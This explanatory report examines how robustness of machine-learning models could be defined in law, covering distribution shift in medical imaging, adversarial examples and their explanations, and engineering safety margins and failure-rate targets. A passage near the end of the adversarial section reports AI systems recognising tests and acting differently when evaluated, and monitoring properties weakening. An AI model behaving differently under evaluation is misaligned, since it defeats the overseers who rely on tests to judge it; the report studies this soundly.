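# Notions of robustness for machine-learning models that policymakers could use in legal frameworks

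## What robustness means and what a law needs from a definition

Robustness, in machine learning, is the ability of a model or system to keep a stated level of performance when stated conditions change. The change may be incidental, as when a hospital buys new equipment, or someone may alter an input to cause an error. Research on deliberate alterations grew quickly after 2013, when computer scientists found that tiny changes to a picture could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of robustness from "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses in healthcare, education, employment and policing, but it sets no measure for robustness. Such a requirement needs a definition precise enough for manufacturers to tell whether their products comply and for authorities to prove violations.

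### How developers train and test a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. To build one that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, developers collect thousands of X-rays with recorded diagnoses rather than writing rules for what pneumonia looks like. A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, in small steps that reduce the gap between its answers and the recorded diagnoses. The trained classifier is a mathematical function that takes the pixels of an X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the software flags the patient.

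A model with millions of parameters can memorise its training examples, so developers hold some of the data back. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes the usual three-way split. Developers use training data to fit the model's parameters and validation data to choose the settings that the training algorithm does not adjust. They keep test data out of the process until the end, then measure the finished model's accuracy, which is the share of test examples it classifies correctly.

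Accuracy on a test set estimates how often the model will be right on new images, if those images are of the same kinds as the test images and in similar proportions. Often they are not. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on a distribution shift.

Accuracy can also mislead. If 2% of the people screened have a disease, a program that clears everybody is 98% accurate. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity (the share of ill people whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom it clears). Many also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold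 for flagging them.

A model can perform much worse in practice than on its test set. In *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection*, the same pneumonia model reached an AUC of 0.955 on children's X-rays from Guangzhou and 0.746 on a sample from a North American collection. Its training images also came from the Guangzhou collection, so the higher figure is hardly a test of how it handles a new source. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports a similar fall in a working hospital, where the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, dropped from 0.831 to 0.653. Some of that drop may be due to abnormal images being rarer in the hospital, where they made up 27.9% of the images, compared with 48.4% of the training data. When abnormal images are rarer, a larger share of flags will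 be false alarms, even if the model handles each kind of image as well as before.

### The model and the system around it

The model is the function that maps pixels to a score, while the system is everything that has to work for the patient to get the right result, including the scanner, the software that processes its images, the threshold, the archive and the radiologist who acts on the flag.

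A British breast-screening study shows the difference. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Google's mammography model ran silently alongside human readers at 12 London sites, with a threshold based on images from 2016. At the two screening services, the model marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall (a return visit for further tests), while the first human readers marked 3.8% and 5.3%. The model's AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier study on stored images, so it still ranked women as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited its scores. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

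Nobody had to retrain the model. An inspector who checked only the model's AUC would have found nothing wrong, even though the system as first installed would have sent far too many healthy women for tests. The distinction between model and system also matters for deliberate interference. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* identifies the points at which someone could alter a tissue image, from the glass slide through the scanner to the hospital archive. Securing the archive makes the system safer without making the model any less vulnerable to altered images.

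### One classifier, three kinds of change

Suppose a hospital now wants to know whether its X-ray classifier is robust. At least three different things could go wrong.

A hospital may replace its scanner. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a mammography model whose threshold was set on one manufacturer's images and which was then run on images from three other makes. The AUC carried over, but the balance between missed cancers and false alarms did not. On one scanner, the model's sensitivity and specificity added up to barely 1.3, where 1 is no better than chance and 2 is perfect, and recalibration with unlabelled images raised the sum to about 1.65. On the other two, recalibration restored the intended balance but left the sum roughly unchanged.

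The sensor may also be noisy. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues, 2025) simulated the grain that comes from a low X-ray dose and the static that comes from the detector's electronics. Heavy grain destroyed the ability to tell a punctured lung from a partly collapsed one (AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.382), while heavy static lowered the AUC by only 0.123. Static did more damage than grain when the task was to tell fluid around the lungs from fluid inside them. These results come from the most extreme noise settings (for grain, around 10 photons per pixel, compared with 1,000 at a realistic low dose), so they show where performance breaks down rather than what to expect in normal clinical use.

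Somebody may also tamper with the image. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes using an image generator to redraw X-rays until classifiers misread them. On a single-disease task, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.56, depending on the classifier, although clinicians read 95.9% of the altered images as before. When the task covered many diseases at once, clinicians read only 73.8% as before. In the remaining quarter or so, the redrawing had apparently changed something a doctor would notice too, so it is less clear that the classifier was at fault.

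A model that withstands one kind of change to its inputs may not withstand another. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) ran the same tests on four chest X-ray models. The AUC of one model, I-JEPA, fell from 0.65 to 0.53 under a deliberate attack but only to 0.63 when the images were too bright. The AUC of another, RadJEPA, did not change under the attack but fell from 0.63 to 0.53 with the brighter images. All four models were weak even before these changes, and the attack was modest, at 80 queries per image, so the results shouldn't be used to choose a product. But they do show that comparing the robustness of two models requires specifying the kind of change.

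### A schema with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote turn this into a definition. Robustness relates a target (the thing that should stay stable) to a modifier (the thing that changes), over a domain (the range of changes that count) and up to a tolerance (how much the target may move). In symbols, with *T* for the target under normal conditions and *T(m)* for the target once someone has set the modifier to *m*:

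distance between *T* and *T(m)* ≤ α, for every *m* in the domain *D*

Here α is the tolerance. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, bring the scheme closer to regulation by asking of any system "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and by tying both answers to the intended use. With illustrative limits, three complete definitions for the X-ray classifier could look like this:

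| | New scanner | Sensor noise | Tampered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness **of** what | Sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold | AUC for each diagnosis | Share of test images classified correctly |
| **To** what | Replacement of the scanner | Grain from a low X-ray dose | Deliberate alteration |
| **Within** what domain | Scanner models named in the manual | Doses down to 250 photons per pixel | Changes a radiologist would not notice, by an attacker with 1,000 queries |
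| **With** what tolerance | Loss of at most 2 percentage points | Loss of at most 0.03 | Loss of at most 10 percentage points |

Leaving out any of the four makes the claim either empty or impossible to meet. Drafters seem most tempted to leave out the domain. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the existing international document on assessing neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No product can do that, because every model's performance falls under some conditions.

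The schema leaves two further choices open. The first is what minimum level of performance to require. Because the schema measures change from a baseline, a classifier that clears every patient counts as perfectly robust even though it is useless. A legal definition therefore has to set a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on how far it may fall. The second choice is how to count failures within the domain. Under the formula above, one condition in which the model fails is enough to break robustness, however rare that condition is. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) instead measures the proportion of random perturbations (changes to an input, accidental or deliberate) under which the model still gives the right answer. One model in the paper classified 90.7% of clean tissue images correctly but only about 40% of versions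 with random motion blur. A worst-case rule would only record that the model failed. A hospital can also use the proportion to estimate roughly how often to expect errors, as long as real blur resembles the simulated kind.

### From general duty to technical requirement

Statutes rarely fill in the four parts themselves. In EU product-safety law, the statute sets a general duty, such as the one in Article 15 of the AI Act, and standards bodies then write a technical specification for meeting it. Once the EU's Official Journal cites that specification, it is a harmonised standard. A manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat the product as lawful on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. There are more than 3,600 such standards, according to a Commission proposal in the files of the Danish parliament's Europaudvalget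 (2025). Using them is voluntary, but anyone who does not must prove compliance some other way. Before sale, the provider or an outside body checks that the product meets its legal requirements, a step called conformity assessment. After sale, market-surveillance authorities can inspect products and order unsafe ones off the market. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a guidance page from Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, warns that even a cited standard may not cover everything the law requires. The rules may also change, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review standardisation, product law and market surveillance together, as a "European product act".

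### Five tests for a legal definition

A notion of robustness can be scientifically sound but useless to the people who apply the law. To be usable in law, it should track harm, be checkable by an outsider, and allow a stated threshold. It should also be hard to satisfy only on paper and achievable with today's technology.

A measure tracks harm if products that score better on it hurt fewer people in use. The AUC did not track harm in London, where it stayed at 0.98 while the model marked two to three times as many women for recall as the first human readers did. A rule based on AUC would have allowed this.

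The second test is whether an assessor or a market-surveillance authority can reach a verdict without taking the provider's word for it. In a 2021 blog post on law and computing, COHUBICOL distinguishes mathematical verification, which proves something about a formal description of a system, from validation, which tests the system's behaviour. Outsiders can recheck a proof, but they also need to know that the formal description matches the product on sale. To repeat an experiment, they need access to the product and to suitable data. Inspectors can also seldom wait as long as Kelly and colleagues, who needed 39 months of follow-up to learn which cancers the readers and the model had missed.

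A threshold consists of a number and a procedure for measuring it. Laboratories already use such thresholds. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* calls for full revalidation when a new scanner model arrives, but for a replacement of the same model it accepts a check that outputs stay within predefined tolerances. Engineers can measure how many extra missed cancers a given tolerance implies, but somebody with the authority to do so must decide how many are acceptable, because that is not an engineering question.

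Tamponi and colleagues worry that vague standards will produce superficial compliance. A provider can meet a duty to "consider" robustness by filing a memo. Numerical requirements can also be met superficially, in a subtler way. Mansur and colleagues retrained part of each model on the same perturbations, at the same strengths, that they then used to test it, and I-JEPA's AUC under attack rose from 0.53 to 0.70. The experiment is reasonable, but it would be weak evidence for a regulator because the result cannot show whether the model became more robust in general or only learned to handle the test conditions. An authority could address this by keeping some of its test conditions secret, but that would make it harder for providers to know in advance what the law requires of them.

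Finally, at least one product must be able to meet the requirement. If none can, the authority must either keep the whole category off the market or leave the requirement unenforced. A ban may be the right policy for some uses of AI, but a legislature should choose it openly rather than impose it by accident through a technical annex. What is attainable will also change. Roschewitz and colleagues restored the balance of sensitivity and specificity on new scanners with as few as 250 unlabelled cases, so an ordinary screening service could meet a duty to recalibrate after a change of scanner.

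## Why ordinary testing missed adversarial examples

Researchers first found adversarial examples in neural networks that had good test results. A neural network is a classifier built from layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. By 2013 such networks were the most accurate systems for recognising photographs, and a low error rate on images held out from training was the usual evidence that they worked.

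### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how little they had to change an image before a network gave a different answer. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would do it:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and every pixel of *x* + *r* staying between 0 and 1

Here *f* is the classifier and ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact answer is hard to compute, so the team used a standard optimisation algorithm to find an approximate one.

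The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. Two of the networks read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images, and misread only 1.64% and 1.54% of the test digits. Typical changes of 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make these networks misread every digit in the training set. A much smaller average change, about 0.0065, made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches.

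The team also tried random noise, and the results suggest why earlier testing had given no warning. Noise of 0.1 per pixel, stronger than the deliberately chosen changes, caused no errors on the same training digits in either network, so a developer who had tested these networks with noise would have called them robust. Even with noise of 1.0, which made the digits hardly readable, about half of the answers were still right.

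A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single calculation. Their fast gradient sign method works out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

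*J* is the quantity that training tries to reduce, θ stands for the network's parameters, *y* is the correct label, and ∇ₓ*J* is the slope of *J* with respect to each pixel. Three models that made few mistakes on ordinary digits failed on nearly all the altered ones:

| Model | Task | Error on ordinary test images | Error on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a single weighted sum) | Telling 3s from 7s | 1.6% | 99% |
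| Maxout network (a type of deep network) | Reading all ten digits | About 1% | 89.4% |
| MP-DBM (a network that also models what digits look like) | Reading all ten digits | 0.88% | 97.5% |

These experiments changed each pixel by 0.25, which is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. In a photograph, changing pixels by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can store was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network. The networks' confidence scores did not reveal the errors either. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so a procedure that referred only low-confidence cases to a human would have caught few of them.

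### Average case and worst case

A test set measures the average case. It estimates

ordinary error = the share of images *x* for which *f*(*x*) is wrong

An attacker is interested in the worst case:

worst-case error = the share of images *x* for which *f*(*x* + δ) is wrong for at least one change δ no larger than ε

Since δ can be zero, the worst-case error is never below the ordinary error, but the definitions don't limit how far above it can be. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an extreme case, a network that classified 94.78% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under a specified attack, was 0%. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale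 of 255.

Collecting more test images does not solve this problem, because each image shows only how the model handles that exact input, not slightly altered versions of it. A test with a million images would estimate the ordinary error rate more precisely than one with ten thousand, but it would reveal no more about how the model handles the altered versions.

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do so well on new images and so badly on near-copies of them. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable, yet so finely scattered that one lies next to almost every image, just as there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number. They had not measured how often such images occur and left the question to later research. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions. When they altered an image of a digit step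 by step in the direction given by their method, the wrong answers began after a short distance and continued over a wide stretch. The direction of the change therefore matters more than the exact point where it ends. It seems odd that random noise should miss such broad regions.

### A worked example

The arithmetic of a linear classifier explains why ordinary testing missed adversarial examples. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of *d* inputs, and every weight has the same size *m*, though some are positive and some negative. Now suppose someone raises or lowers each input by ε.

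An attacker who knows the weights can choose each sign to match. Every input then adds ε*m* to the score, and the total shift is

ε*md*

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of *d* independent terms, each equally likely to be +ε*m* or −ε*m*, has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

ε*m*√*d*

The chosen change is therefore stronger than a typical random one by a factor of √*d*, although both alter every input by the same amount. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so *d* is 150,528 and √*d* is about 388.

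Suppose ε is one step out of 255, *m* is 0.01, and an image scores 3 points above the threshold. The chosen change shifts the score by 5.9 points and reverses the answer, while a random change typically shifts it by 0.015. Any pattern whose signs are right for about 75% of the inputs will reverse the answer, so an attacker has many to choose from. Random signs, however, are right for 50% of the inputs, give or take about 0.13 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of this kind, puts the chance that a random pattern succeeds below 1 in 10⁸⁴⁰⁰, so no programme of random testing would find a failure. Larger random changes would not solve the problem, because matching the effect of one chosen step per colour value would take random changes of 388 steps on a scale that has only 255.

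The factor of √*d* seems to carry over to real networks, even though they are not linear. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves it for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the answer switches) is nearly flat around the image. Its estimates closely matched the behaviour of deep networks of the time. The early digit experiments fit roughly too. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives a factor of 28, and the noise that caused errors on half of the digits was about 16 times as strong as the chosen changes.

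Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search for the most harmful change only within *k* randomly chosen directions. The change then has to be about √(*d*/*k*) times as large as the smallest one that works without this restriction. With 1% of the directions, that factor is 10. For the 224×224 image, the factor for random noise is 388, so even this limited attacker is far more dangerous than random noise.

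The same cancellation explains why training on noisy images gives so little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise of the same size as their attack. Depending on the type of noise, the networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples instead reduced the error to 17.9%. A provider who reports that a product "was trained and tested with noise" has therefore shown very little about how it behaves under attack.

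### Why a wrong answer lies so close

The arithmetic explains how small changes add up. It doesn't explain why trained networks have weights that an attacker can exploit, or whether better training could avoid such weights. Researchers have proposed several answers, and three have received most of the attention.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method treats the whole network as if it were linear, and its success is evidence for this explanation. So is the fact that one altered image often fools several networks, which would be expected if networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. When a deep maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of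 the time. The team also tested two rival explanations. If the quirks of individual networks caused the errors, averaging several networks should remove them, but a group of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits. If the cause was learning only to separate digits rather than learning what they look like, the MP-DBM, which does learn what they look like, should have resisted the attacks, but it was also vulnerable.

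*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear account. Many modern networks are made up of many linear pieces, and the paper's method finds every piece along a line between two images. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, and the directions chosen by the fast gradient sign method tended to cross more pieces than random directions did. This refutes the assumption that a network is a single linear function around each image. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that networks are *nearly* linear over short distances, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope.

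A second group of researchers looked for an explanation in the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) summarises the main theorems. If a sphere or cube with very many dimensions is divided into a few regions, none of them negligibly small, most of its points will lie close to a border, wherever the borders run. Any classifier that divides up the space in this way will therefore have adversarial examples almost everywhere, however it was trained.

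The theorems assume that the data are spread evenly through the space. Real images are not, so the theorems do not prove that a law requiring complete resistance to small changes in photographs would be impossible to meet. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) notes that photographs of one class cluster tightly, which breaks the assumption, but finds that the number of dimensions still matters. On one set of images, the average squared change per pixel needed to cause an error fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the way real data are arranged or some property of neural networks.

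Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to what networks learn. For each class, they considered all possible images that a network confidently assigns to it and estimated in how many independent directions those images vary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. By their estimates, real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 directions, while the images that a non-robust network accepted as cats, for example, varied in about 3,060. Most of these images look like static. A region with so many dimensions fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. In a simplified model, the expected squared distance from a random point to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's number of dimensions rises from a few to all 3,072.

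According to the theory, networks with smaller regions should resist attacks better, and across 18 networks they did. This correlation doesn't show that smaller regions cause robustness, because the training methods that make networks robust may well shrink the regions as a side effect. Still, human vision is a classifier that small changes of this kind do not fool, which is evidence against reading the geometry theorems as proof that every classifier must be vulnerable.

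The third account starts from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With the correct label *y* written as +1 or −1, a feature *g* is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of *y* · *g*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has picked the worst permitted change for each image:

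average of the minimum over δ of *y* · *g*(*x* + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Many features may predict the label well on ordinary images but indicate the wrong label after a tiny change to the image. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish these fragile features from sturdy ones like the shape of an ear.

To show that fragile features exist, the team altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as something else, then relabelled the image with that wrong class. A picture that any person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. It reached good accuracy, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really do go with cats, rather than meaningless noise. The team also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features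 that an attack-resistant network relied on. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way withstood attacks much better than usual.

This is the most direct evidence for any of the three accounts, though it does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues note that others have constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. The fragile features may also be of different kinds. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates small patterns that belong to a meaningful shape from accidents of data collection. Better data collection could remove the accidents, but it would probably not remove fine detail that belongs to the object.

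The three accounts are compatible, and each may be part of the explanation. Fragile features could explain which weights a network learns, near-linearity could explain how small changes to the input add up, and high dimension could explain why there are so many changes to choose from. The account based on features is the most awkward for a regulator, because a test set from the same source as the training data contains the same fragile patterns, and a model that relies on them scores better on the test. A rule that demanded only higher test accuracy could therefore reward models for relying on patterns that make them easy to attack.

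### Whether such inputs are rare in practice

When somebody is trying to cause an error, how often it happens depends on who stands to gain and how hard the attack is, not on the odds of an accident. A provider might point out that no camera or scanner would ever produce these inputs by accident. That is plainly right for the worked example, where the odds are below 1 in 10⁸⁴⁰⁰, but it doesn't show that deliberate errors will be rare.

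An attacker may not need access to a model to fool it, although the attack then takes a more noticeable change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. They altered test images to fool a network trained on one half, then tested the images on a network trained on the other. Changes just large enough to fool the first network caused 5.9% errors in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise. When the team strengthened the change to 0.1 per pixel, errors rose to 43%, while noise of the same strength caused 2.7%.

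Attacks can also work on physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier then misidentified it as a different sign, which the researchers had picked in advance, in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The stickers were easy to see but looked like ordinary graffiti. Because the experiment tested only a sign classifier, it is stronger evidence about the model than about a complete vehicle, which might have a map or a second sensor to correct the mistake.

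Models also often fail without an attacker, although most of these failures are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) collected unaltered photographs that one well-known classifier got wrong and tested other classifiers on them. One of these classified only about 2% correctly. Because the researchers selected the photographs for difficulty, this figure does not estimate accuracy in daily use, but it does show that different models share weaknesses that a standard test set barely covers. The tissue-image classifier failed under simulated motion blur even though its test images were not specially chosen.

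Whether the argument from rarity holds therefore depends on whether anyone gains by fooling the product. If a hospital uses a classifier to sort its own archive, probably nobody does, and average failure rates under realistic conditions are the right thing to regulate. But a filter for illegal images or a face-recognition gate at a border has opponents who will look for inputs that make it fail. For products like these, a low error rate on a test set is weak evidence of robustness, however large the test set.

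### Image models in 2025 and 2026, and models that recognise tests

Image classifiers remain vulnerable more than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, although training on such examples has helped a good deal. One of the more robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined had a robust accuracy of 71.07% on CIFAR-10, under the same limit of 8 steps that left the ordinary network with 0%. It still failed on nearly three in ten of these small, simple photographs. Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit, because a stronger attack may find errors that existing ones missed, as has happened with many published defences.

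Training on far more data has not removed the underlying pattern either. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their measurements on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from a huge collection. The images that CLIP strongly matched with "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, and the result was about the same when a string of random letters replaced the caption. These measurements describe geometry, not successful attacks, but earlier work had already found adversarial examples for CLIP. In August 2026, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* still listed adversarial examples as a reason not to trust deep networks.

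In a newer form of the problem, AI systems can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so even a realistic sample of tasks may not represent how they behave in use. The UK's AI Security Institute found in its pre-release testing that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice (discussed in cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

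## Safety margins, failure rates and redundancy in engineering

Engineers who build aircraft and power stations also have to guarantee performance in conditions that tests cannot fully cover. They use safety margins, limits on how often a system may fail, and backups, and regulators have enforced such rules for decades. Each method relies on assumptions about how machines fail, and some of these assumptions do not hold for learned models such as the X-ray classifier.

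### The factor of safety

A factor of safety is the ratio of the load a part can bear to the largest load engineers expect it to meet. If they expect a bracket to carry at most 10 kilonewtons (the weight of about a tonne) and use a factor of 1.5, they build it to carry 15. The *Factor of safety* rule for large aircraft in the US Code of Federal Regulations sets a factor of 1.5 unless another provision applies. The Code's rules for helicopters define the largest load expected in service as the "limit load", and that load multiplied by the factor of safety as the "ultimate load".

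An older rule for small aircraft, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), allowed the structure to bend under loads up to the limit load, but not to suffer harmful permanent deformation. It also required the structure to withstand the ultimate load for at least three seconds.

A safety factor of 1.5 gives little protection if engineers have misjudged the loads. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) therefore required makers of large aircraft to validate their load calculations with measurements in flight, unless they could show that the calculations were reliable. The strength of a part may also be uncertain, so for small aircraft, current rules in the eCFR require a "special factor" for parts that are likely to deteriorate early or that vary in manufacture.

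The method also assumes that loads lie on a single scale. If a bracket holds 15 kilonewtons, it will hold any smaller load in the same direction, such as 10, so one test covers them all. Metal also usually bends before it breaks, which gives inspectors some warning.

Neither assumption holds for the handwriting networks in the 2013 experiments. If load is measured by the size of the change to an image, both networks withstood random noise more than 1.5 times as strong as the deliberately chosen changes that made them fail. A noise test would therefore have indicated a factor of safety that they did not have. The networks also had no equivalent of bending, because a classifier's answer switches all at once even when its score changes gradually.

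The factor of safety carries over to machine-learning models when a change runs along a single scale from mild to severe. If a manual allows X-ray doses down to 250 photons per pixel, a rule could require the classifier to work at 167, which is 250 divided by 1.5. Testers would still have to check the doses in between, because lower doses produce noisier images, and a model that works on very noisy images won't necessarily work on less noisy ones.

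### Stability margins and robust design

An autopilot measures an aircraft's pitch, compares it with the intended pitch and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. If such a feedback loop reacts too strongly or too late, each correction overshoots and the oscillations grow. Control engineers calculate how far a loop is from that point. The gain margin is the factor by which the reaction could strengthen before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle. Common targets are a factor of 2 and 45 degrees (0.785 radians). Dividing the angle by the loop's crossover frequency, roughly the fastest rate at which it still corrects errors well, gives a delay. For a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second:

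tolerable delay = 0.785 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.16 seconds

These margins depend on a good mathematical model of the aircraft, and each allows for an error in only one quantity at a time. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that a standard design method, which minimises the average error under assumed random disturbances, can produce controllers with arbitrarily small margins. Ordinary training of a neural network also minimises an average error, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a margin. The closest counterpart to a margin for a neural network is a bound on how much its output can change when its input changes. Engineers can use this bound to calculate a distance the input can move without changing the network's answer.

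The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi worked on products that have to tolerate variation which manufacturers cannot cheaply remove. In a well-known case from the 1950s, tiles came out of a kiln in different sizes because the heat was uneven. Instead of rebuilding the kiln, the company added lime to the clay, and the sizes varied less. Taguchi's method tests several designs under a few deliberately varied disturbances, such as temperature, and looks for the one with the smallest average loss:

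average loss = *k* · [(average result − target)² + variance]

Here *k* converts deviations into money. This method suits incidental changes to a model's inputs. For example, a developer can test several versions of an X-ray classifier on images taken with different scanners, doses and brightness settings, then choose the version with the highest and most consistent sensitivity.

The method doesn't suit deliberate changes, because it averages over disturbances, while an attacker picks the worst combination. The difference is small when there are few disturbances. If seven disturbances have equal and additive effects, the worst combination is √7, or about 2.6, times as harmful as a typical random one, so a good average is a fairly good guide to the worst case. It is almost no guide for random changes to pixels, where the ratio in the earlier worked example was 388.

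### Failure-rate targets

Regulators can also limit how often a system may fail. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the aviation target to accident statistics, which suggested that aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. The goal became fewer than one. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may have a probability of at most

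(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, still uses the one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic failures, which usually destroy the aircraft. It allows about 1 in 10 million for hazardous failures and 1 in 100,000 for major ones. Under the guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and the numbers only supplement engineering judgement. Its definition of external events includes lightning, icing and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, so the one-in-a-billion target is not a precedent for a rule about deliberate attacks.

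Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on electronic systems working correctly. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Chance of failure when needed, for functions needed only occasionally | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
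| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a model errs on 1% of images and every error is dangerous. If it served as an emergency function that rarely has to act, it would fall within the range for SIL 1. If it instead processed one image per second, it would make 36 errors per hour, 3.6 million times the upper hourly limit for the same level. An accuracy figure cannot show whether a product is safe enough unless the rule also states how often safety depends on the product's output.

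Nobody can confirm the strictest of these targets by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still need 114 years. Correcting faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure records of six programs and estimated that just finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

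Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input per day would need only 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Many AI products, such as those that sort job applications, are more like this system than like an autopilot. But the testing would still require more than 400 million inputs, and testers would need to know the correct answer for each.

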